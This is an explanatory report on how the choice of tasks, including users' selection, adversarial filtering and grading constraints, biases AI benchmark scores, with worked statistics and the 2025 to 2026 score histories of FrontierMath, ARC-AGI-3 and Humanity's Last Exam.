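# Hard tasks and easy tasks in the evaluation of AI: how the choice of tasks shapes what we conclude

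## The question: does AI look capable because its tasks are easy?

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people give it tasks and use the results to draw conclusions about what it can do. Companies use these conclusions to compare their models with those of competitors, and governments use them to judge risks. The conclusions depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the system. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any request a person can type, so evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible tasks.

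People make two opposite complaints about the tasks used to judge AI. The first is that AI looks better than it is because people mostly ask it for easy things, such as a recipe without eggs, a polite email, or a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. It does these well, so users come to believe it could do much more. The second is that AI looks worse than it is because people who write tests look for things it cannot do. Nobody learns much from a test on which every model scores 99%, so test makers replace it with a harder one, and the scores in the news stay low even while the models improve. The economist Tyler Cowen described both habits in July 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, and proposed weighting tasks by how people actually use AI.

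The complaints sound incompatible, but one system can justify both of them. Suppose that it succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If nine-tenths of the tasks are easy, its overall score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

If nine-tenths of them are hard, the same system scores

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%.

Both figures are correct. Someone whose requests are 90% easy will find that 88.5% matches their experience quite well. But either figure can mislead a reader who applies it to a different mix of tasks. An office whose work is half easy and half hard would get a 62.5% success rate from this system, and its manager could not have worked that out from either total alone. The manager could have calculated it from the separate rates, 95% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones, which is a good reason to ask for success rates at each level of difficulty before asking for a total.

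In one sense the answer is yes, because easier tasks raise any score. But we need evidence to tell whether the tasks people have watched AI do are easier or harder than the tasks they want to know about, and by how much.

### Capability, performance and the task pool

A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its performance is what it did on one occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made much the same distinction in 1965, between competence and performance, and cognitive scientists have relied on it since. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises the usual definition for machine learning, which comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. On their account, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The quotation marks avoid a debate about whether models have intentions. "Reliably" rules out lucky hits,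 and Harding and Sharadin also rule out success that comes from memorising the answers or gaming the test.

Test performance can overstate or understate capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. A language model resembles the cheat when its training data contained the test questions, which evaluators call contamination. It can also resemble the anxious student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a false-belief test, in which the subject must recognise that someone else believes something untrue. A raw model may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has this ability.

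When psychologists study people, they consider both that a good answer may be luck and that a bad one may come from a badly put question. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models almost always consider only the first possibility. That seems hard to defend, since they should be as ready to question a failure as a success.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators have to infer a capability from performance on many varied tasks, because nobody can observe it directly. A single brilliant demonstration or embarrassing mistake therefore settles little. Evaluators also have to state the conditions of the test, which a bare claim that "AI cannot do" something leaves out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want them to report the model version, the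 full wording of the prompts, the tools available to the system and its computing budget, because even minor variations in a prompt can change the results considerably.

The task pool is the full set of tasks that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the work in an occupation or all the requests users send in a month. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems on the same test. It is nearly always a sample from a larger pool, but hardly ever a random one. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on professional exams in 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The bar exam was the benchmark, while the pool most readers cared about was legal work.

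A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the tasks observed differ systematically from the task pool. If a sample is small but random, adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise. If the sample leans towards easy tasks, adding more of the same kind gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Whether a sample is biased depends on the pool, so the same exam questions can fairly represent the tasks of a cramming school but not those of a law firm.

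### Three measures of difficulty

This report has so far used "easy" and "hard" without defining them. Evaluators can measure a task's difficulty in at least three ways: by how long a person needs for it, by how often people fail at it, or by how often AI models fail at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or the times people took while testing the task for quality. It then estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Human failure rate is the older measure, familiar from school examinations, and it can differ a good deal from human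 time. Anyone can copy out a telephone directory, though it takes weeks, while most people fail to solve a good riddle that takes only a minute. Model failure rate is the most convenient of the three measures for benchmark builders, but it risks circularity. If "hard" means "what models fail at", AI fails at hard tasks by definition, and the difficulty of every task changes whenever a company releases a better model.

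Making coffee is easy by both human measures, since it takes a person a few minutes and hardly anybody fails, but it is hard by model failure rate. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On software tasks, METR's estimate for a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than twenty. METR found a similar gap among tasks done on a computer. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate it than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

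Even within software, the time a task takes a human leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, length has almost no bearing on how difficult a task is for AI. OpenAI also found no correlation between the pay for a freelance programming job and a model's success at it, and METR had no explanation for this result.

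*Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates the difficulty of a piece of work from the difficulty that the surrounding organisation adds. The organisation makes work harder when colleagues each hold part of the knowledge, somebody else has the authority to decide, interests diverge, or the situation changes halfway through. Much of this added difficulty falls under messiness, meaning the features of real work that tests tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, missing context and other people. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both people and models. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, not as two hours of work for someone who already knows the project.

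### Four ways in which tasks get selected

Selection happens at several points between the task pool and the figure that a reader finally sees. Four kinds come up again and again:

- User selection: people bring to AI the tasks they expect it to do well, which usually pushes the success rate up.
- Headroom selection: benchmark makers choose tasks that current models mostly fail, so that there is progress left to measure, and this pushes scores down.
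- Grading selection: evaluators choose tasks whose answers they can check cheaply or automatically, which usually pushes scores up, because developers can train models on exactly that kind of task.
- Reporting selection: people and companies publish successes more often than failures, so the public record usually suggests a higher success rate than the full set of attempts would.

These directions are tendencies, and there are exceptions. A programmer who finds it quicker to do the simple parts of the job alone may turn to AI only when stuck, which makes their requests harder than the job as a whole. A chatbot's ridiculous mistake can also get more attention than its many sound answers.

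Several kinds of selection can also affect the same test. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. This is headroom selection. Its time-horizon tasks also have answers that a computer can check. AI companies train their models on such tasks by letting a model make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that pass. METR concludes that to write gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, it would have to build more realistic training exercises than the companies do. Headroom selection lowers METR's scores and grading selection raises them, and there is no particular reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists both habits among the reasons why benchmark scores differ from real-world usefulness.

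Selective reporting worries people who write rules for AI. Carro and colleagues warn that governments without well-designed evaluations may end up relying on selectively reported information. They repeat other researchers' advice to include tasks of mixed difficulty in a test and analyse how many there are of each kind. If an evaluator followed this advice for the imaginary system with rates of 95% and 30%, and also published a score for each level, readers could compute the total for their own mix of tasks. This helps less with real tasks, because someone still has to decide which measure of difficulty to sort them by.

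### Hard does not mean unsolved

As of December 2026, AI systems can do many things that are hard for people. They complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open theorems. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of research mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The newsletter Latent Space described both benchmarks as completely saturated, meaning that models score too high on them for the scores to tell the models apart.

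The same generation of models still falls short on work that sounds much less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on ordinary tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. In November, METR also added tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, but that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. The staff did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

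*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar unevenness in a single project. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's newest model to recreate as a website a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched, wrote and built the site, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the commentary explained the rhythm of poems without taking into account what Auden had written about them. The model didn't notice any of these faults itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

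## How the choice of tasks changes a measured score

The imaginary system with success rates of 95% and 30% scored 88.5% on one mix of tasks and 36.5% on another. Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty, but the score is calculated the same way. It is the average of the system's success curve, which gives its probability of success at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of the chosen tasks at each level.

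### When people bring the tasks they expect to work

Suppose a company has 200 tasks, each of which would take a person an hour. Half involve tidying a data table, and an AI system succeeds on 90% of those. The other half involve finding out why two tables don't match, and it succeeds on 30% of those. Its success rate across all 200 tasks is 60%. But the staff have a fair idea of what it is good at, so they give it 80 of the tidying tasks and only 20 of the others. It succeeds on 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, so the company's records show a success rate of 78%.

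The general formula needs two quantities for each task: the probability p that the system succeeds at it, and the probability s that somebody brings it to the system. Writing E for an average over the whole task pool, the observed success rate is E[ps] / E[s]. The covariance of p and s measures how far they rise and fall together, and its definition is Cov(p, s) = E[ps] − E[p]E[s]. Rearranging gives

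E[ps] / E[s] = E[p] + Cov(p, s) / E[s].

E[p] is the true rate for the pool, so the last term is the distortion. In the example, E[ps] is 0.39, E[p] is 0.60 and E[s] is 0.50. The covariance is therefore 0.39 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09, and the distortion is 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

The staff don't have to be good judges for this to matter. If they brought 60 tidying tasks and 40 of the others, the recorded score would still be 66%. If they did most of the tidying themselves and turned to the system when stuck, bringing 20 tidying tasks and 80 of the others, the score would be 42%. Sorting the tasks by human time wouldn't reveal the difference, because every task takes a person an hour.

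Survey statisticians use the same formula. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives it for large datasets that nobody drew at random. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the error as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that the dataset covers, σ is the spread of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the dataset. The number of records enters the formula only through f. The company's records cover half of its tasks, σ is 0.49 for outcomes that are either success or failure, and ρ works out to 0.37. A random sample of only about seven tasks would have the same typical error of 18 points. So if the company had two million tasks and records of one million, those records would estimate the overall success rate about as well as seven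 tasks chosen at random. Meng called this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" (quoted in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026).

### When benchmark makers keep only the failures

Benchmark makers who need hard questions run a model on a large set of candidates and throw out those it answers correctly, a procedure called adversarial filtering. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, used several models for this filtering.

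Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B is equally likely to fail the questions A got right and the ones A got wrong. The benchmark maker keeps only the 400 questions that A failed. A scores zero on these, or slightly more if it answers them again, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. B still gets 60% of them right. A leaderboard based on these questions would put B far ahead of A, even though the two models are equally able.

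Real models tend to fail on the same questions. If both models solve a share a of all the questions, and the correlation between their errors is r, they both fail with probability (1 − a)² + r·a(1 − a). Dividing this by A's failure rate, 1 − a, gives B's failure rate on the kept questions, so B scores a(1 − r) on them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation for 15 models current in mid-2026. It averaged 0.46 on a mixture of older benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. With those values, B's score would fall from 60% to 32% or 37%. Correlated errors therefore narrow the unfair gap between A and B, but they do so by lowering B's score, even though B had no part in the filtering. At a correlation of 1, both models score zero, so the benchmark correctly ranks them as equal but doesn't show that each can solve 60% of all the questions.

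Models from the same company have somewhat more correlated errors (0.53 against 0.46 on Chen's easier mixture), so filtering tasks against one model lowers the scores of that company's other models the most. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often in their wrong answers, even across companies. This suggests that models' mistakes have common causes, though it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which is what matters for filtering.

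Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried the procedure with 18 different models as the filter. The models are old now, but the results fit the arithmetic. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it served as the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the filter, partly because models are hard to tell apart when their scores are close to chance.

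Filtering out easy questions with a panel of models is gentler than filtering with a single model. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU, leaves out questions that more than half of a panel of eight models got right. One model's answer therefore matters only when exactly four of the other seven got the question right. The question then stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model passes, so being on the panel can never raise a model's score. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved this and measured the penalty on stored results. With random panels of eight, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points on a programming benchmark and 6.5 on MMLU. With 96 models on the programming panel, the reduction was 0.4 points. Related models that were not on the panel lost less than a point. Among systems that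 scored clearly above guessing on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, the filter reversed the order of 7 pairs out of 595, about as many as a random selection of questions would. A panel-filtered benchmark can therefore still rank good models fairly well, even though their scores on it are far below what they can do on the original questions.

Filtering also collects broken questions, since a model "fails" any question with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a model solves 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps the 30 broken questions along with 97 real failures, so the share of broken questions rises from 3% to 24%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited apparent failures by leading models across six benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks. Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators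 had disagreed most on the questions that survived strong filters.

### Item response theory and the Rosetta Stone

If a score mixes up the system with the tasks, it makes sense to estimate the two separately. Psychologists developed item response theory for this purpose, so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. In its common form each test-taker has an ability C, and each question, or item, has a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, links them:

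probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 3. Its score depends on which items it gets, even though its ability stays at 2. A computer program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit the record of which models got which items right.

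Items that everyone passes or everyone fails give almost no information about ability. The information an item gives is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing it, and is greatest at p = 0.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used this to cut the cost of testing by keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier systems had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the rankings mostly intact, but predictions of the systems' actual scores were much less reliable. The rankings may be enough for someone choosing between two products, but a manager can't use them to estimate how much of the office's work either product could do.

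Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single item and a model's score on it as the probability of success. Their data had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. If some models took both an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. These choices of zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

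Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index, to show why a benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability, matters. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI might think AI had made a sudden leap.

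The method corrects quite well for tests that are harder or easier overall, but it takes the choice of benchmarks as given. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and leaves out much economically useful work. Splitting a benchmark into two halves makes it count twice, even though the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues also think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on those were low. When every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell a very hard test from an impossible one. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this problem, because they report results whatever the outcome.

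Adversarial filtering violates an assumption of item response theory, which is that once we know a model's ability, its failure on one item doesn't help predict its result on the next. If a benchmark consists of items that model A failed, the method would give A a much lower ability estimate than model B.

A single scale also can't represent the fact that people and models find different tests hard. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each test-taker four abilities, which predict scores better than one does. But only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled in, and the calculation settled on one set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least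 as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently.

### Rating what each task demands

All these calculations measure difficulty by how often models fail, which introduces circularity. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to rate tasks without looking at who fails them. They wrote 18 rating guides for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds, each running from 0 to "5 or more". A language model then used the guides to rate 16,108 questions. A false-belief test, for instance, may need level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For each of 15 models, the researchers plotted how success fell as each demand rose, and estimated 18 abilities from the curves. Adding a new model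 doesn't change the others' results.

We can use these profiles to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. A total score can't be used to explain a failure in this way. For example, we can't tell from DeepSeek-R1's widely reported score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition how likely it is to solve the easiest problem or the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that their ratings predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that work directly from the text of the questions. They also found that many benchmarks lack questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to test, and also require other abilities.

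One of the 18 scales, volume, deals with making a test harder by putting more work into each question. If a question contains ten additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets 95% of single additions right will pass about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The question looks much harder even though it demands no more skill at arithmetic.

Several projects have extended the approach. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts the demand levels into the share of the world's population that would succeed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies similar ratings to propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts how difficult a programming task will be before any system has tried it. The predictions improved when they were based on the existing code and the reference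 solution as well as the written instructions, which suggests that the instructions alone don't capture all of a task's difficulty.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. Her 85% success rate is of little use unless we also know how high the bars were, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three. They profiled six AI systems on their own set of 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees what their work required. They could not measure how demanding the work was, because most jobs have no collection of tasks to rate, so the employees weighted the importance of each capability instead. The resulting suitability scores can suggest where a trial is worth running, but they don't test whether a system can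 do the job. In general, rating scales help most with self-contained questions, because the complications of real work don't appear in the text of a prompt, where they could be rated.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Someone who knows how a sample was selected can sometimes correct the bias. In the company with 200 tasks, staff brought 80% of the tidying tasks and 20% of the others. Counting each tidying task 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) and each of the others five times (1 / 0.2) makes each group count as 100 tasks, and the success rate returns to 60%. The estimate is no longer biased, but it is less precise because 20 tasks carry half of the weight. An analyst who knows only each group's share of the whole pool can make the same correction by weighting the two success rates by those shares.

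Weighting doesn't work when some tasks never enter the sample, because there are no records of them to weight. Suppose that the company also has 100 tasks that nobody brings to the system, such as phoning suppliers about disputed invoices. The success rate over all 300 tasks could be anything from 40%, if the system would fail all 100, to 73%, if it would succeed at all of them.

Missing tasks can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Li calculates that if one system leads by 6 points on a benchmark that leaves out 60% of the task pool, the order over the whole pool flips when that system trails by more than 4 points on the missing tasks, a drop of more than 10 points (6 / 0.6) from its lead on the benchmark. Li found a real reversal in a benchmark for programs that predict links between word meanings. DistMult narrowly led ConvE, but ConvE came out ahead once Li restored the word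 meanings that the benchmark had left out, about 63% of the candidates. This happened in only one of 15 pairs of programs, and the reversal disappeared when Li weighted the restored meanings to match the originals in how well connected they were. Even so, reweighting the benchmark's own contents could not have revealed it.

The problem is harder to see when the reasons for choosing a task aren't recorded. If the company logs every task as "spreadsheet, one hour", the two kinds look identical, so reweighting by task type and length changes nothing and the estimate stays at 78%. In general, reweighting by category removes the part of the covariance that comes from differences between categories, but not the part within each category. Users add a good deal to the second part when they choose tasks by what they already know, such as which of their contracts are routine or which bugs they have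 half solved.

Collecting a larger log or studying it more carefully doesn't help with this. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate the correlation between selection and outcome from the selected cases alone. Medical researchers have the same problem with hospital records, which cover only the people who came to the hospital. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) states that when the selection weights are unknown, results from such records generally don't apply to the population of interest. The analyst needs some evidence from outside the selected sample, but not much. If the company drew 100 of its tasks at random and gave them all to the system, the measured success rate would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true rate.

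## Benchmarks built from tasks that current models fail

The makers of hard benchmarks usually publish their rules for choosing tasks, whereas a company's log rarely records why staff brought one task to an AI system and not another. We can use the published rules to work out whether the choice of tasks raises or lowers scores. Benchmark makers want headroom, meaning room for scores to improve. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's work on benchmarks, recommended trying a task of the intended kind on a current system before building a benchmark, and thinking of a harder task if the system succeeds. He said that if half a day of effort can't get a system to do something that people want done, that task can be the basis for a benchmark.

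### How the makers choose

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applied this rule question by question. Specialists in many subjects wrote questions with short, definite answers. Several leading models then tried each question, and human reviewers saw only those the models got wrong. The 2,500 questions that remain cover mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. The best models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025, which is unsurprising because a question was included only if models had failed it.

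FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, sorts them by how hard mathematicians judge them to be. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that would challenge a young researcher. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, has about 50 research-level problems. Although these ratings don't depend on which models fail, the problem writers knew what current models could do and aimed beyond it. They also needed answers that a computer can check, such as a large number, which excludes proofs, the majority of what mathematicians publish.

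The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to expose gaps between what people and machines can do. The AI researcher François Chollet made the first set in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, explains this choice by saying that he does not think AI has reached general intelligence as long as anyone can still find such problems. When models catch up with one version, the foundation looks for another gap.

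The foundation set up a small game studio for its third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the studio selects games. A developer writes a description, colleagues review it, and the developer builds a prototype with several levels and no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. A program then presses buttons at random, and the studio rejects any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Finally, ten members of the public play the game, and the studio keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of ten people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The average person scored 66% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

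*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 experts helped to build it, contributing completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Every task needs a result that can be checked against a reference or a clear set of criteria. "Design an RPG game with monsters" would not qualify, but rebuilding a particular existing game would, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with those of the original. This grading selection favours tasks that involve copying existing work over tasks that involve designing something new.

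Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has tasks that current systems can partly do, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks, on which most systems score zero. The best system on Last-Exam completed one task out of 38, but a low score there mostly follows from how Sun and colleagues describe the tier. The best Full-Spectrum result, 23.6% of tasks fully completed, is more informative because they chose those tasks to cover the fields and not for their difficulty.

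METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it mostly aims for tasks a year or two beyond current models, which requires forecasting what models will soon be able to do. If benchmark makers forecast well, models will score near zero on a new benchmark at first and pass most of it within about two years. A low score at launch shows that the makers found tasks beyond current models, as they intended, but it is weak evidence that later models will fail too.

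### What became of the low scores

The history of three recent benchmarks lets us test this, provided that we compare like with like.

| Benchmark | At launch | Later | Are the scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A few of about 50 problems (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Roughly: the later score is for version 2 of the problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% (model of November 2026) | Mostly: same scoring method, but the prompt changed |
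| ARC-AGI-3, company's own memory settings | No score | 100% (November 2026) | No launch score to compare |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% of tasks fully completed (June 2026) | 59.3% (September 2026) | No: the measures appear to differ |

The 97.6% on FrontierMath is GPT-6 Astra's score, from a table that OpenAI published with the model. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark's version changed, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Progress was also fast on version 2 alone. Two models from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.2% and 83.0% on it, so most of the problems they missed were solved within about two months.

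ARC-AGI-3 has the clearest record, although its scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore come from extra moves as well as from failure, but a model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, in twice the human's moves, would still score 1.7%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it had made very little progress.

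Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 80% in about eight months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title, which date from the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions that the foundation reworded its prompt during this period, so the first and last scores don't come from identical tests.

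The better-known figure of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. The model scored above 96% with these features even at the lowest reasoning-effort settings, while its scores in the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

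OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July. The foundation's software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and once the record of the game grew too long, it also dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, where OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it tests every model the same way to keep the comparison fair. The 99.9% is the better measure of GPT-6 Astra's capability, but the 62.7% is better for comparison with the launch scores, because nobody ran the launch models with those features across the hidden games.

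Some of the launch models' failures may have come from the set-up too. In one game, extra software written by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score stayed at 0% with the same software.

Even the benchmark's makers drew too strong a conclusion from the early results. Before the launch, they expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the systems finished. But GPT-6 Astra, with its own memory features, used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

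The rise in published scores on Agents' Last Exam, from 24.0% at launch to 59.3%, is not good evidence of rapid progress. The launch figure is the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in full, working in the company's Codex software. The later figure, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from an OpenAI table that does not state the measure or the tier. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, the one model in both sets of results, fully completed 22.0% of the tasks, while OpenAI's table gives it 48.7%. A large part of the apparent rise must therefore come from a difference in scoring, tasks or set-up. Partial credit could explain much of it, since Fable 5's average score in the original results works out at about 40%. Within OpenAI's table, the rise from Fable 5, a model from June, to GPT-6 Astra in September is only 11 points.

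Each new version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years, until late 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top score of 3.0% in May 2025, two months after that version came out, and by July 2026 several models were above 90%. Models passed the third version in less than six months, if we count results that use the companies' own memory features. Some other benchmarks have lasted longer than these later versions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years, by Burnham's estimate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score in OpenAI's September table is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1 using tools, and faulty questions may partly explain why it is not higher.

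### Wrong answer keys and handicapped models

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the wrong answer keys that filtering keeps, but this is difficult when only a few specialists can solve the questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and a second group of experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 (some only in the explanation of the answer), and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. Most of these 689 were in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where answers are harder to verify.

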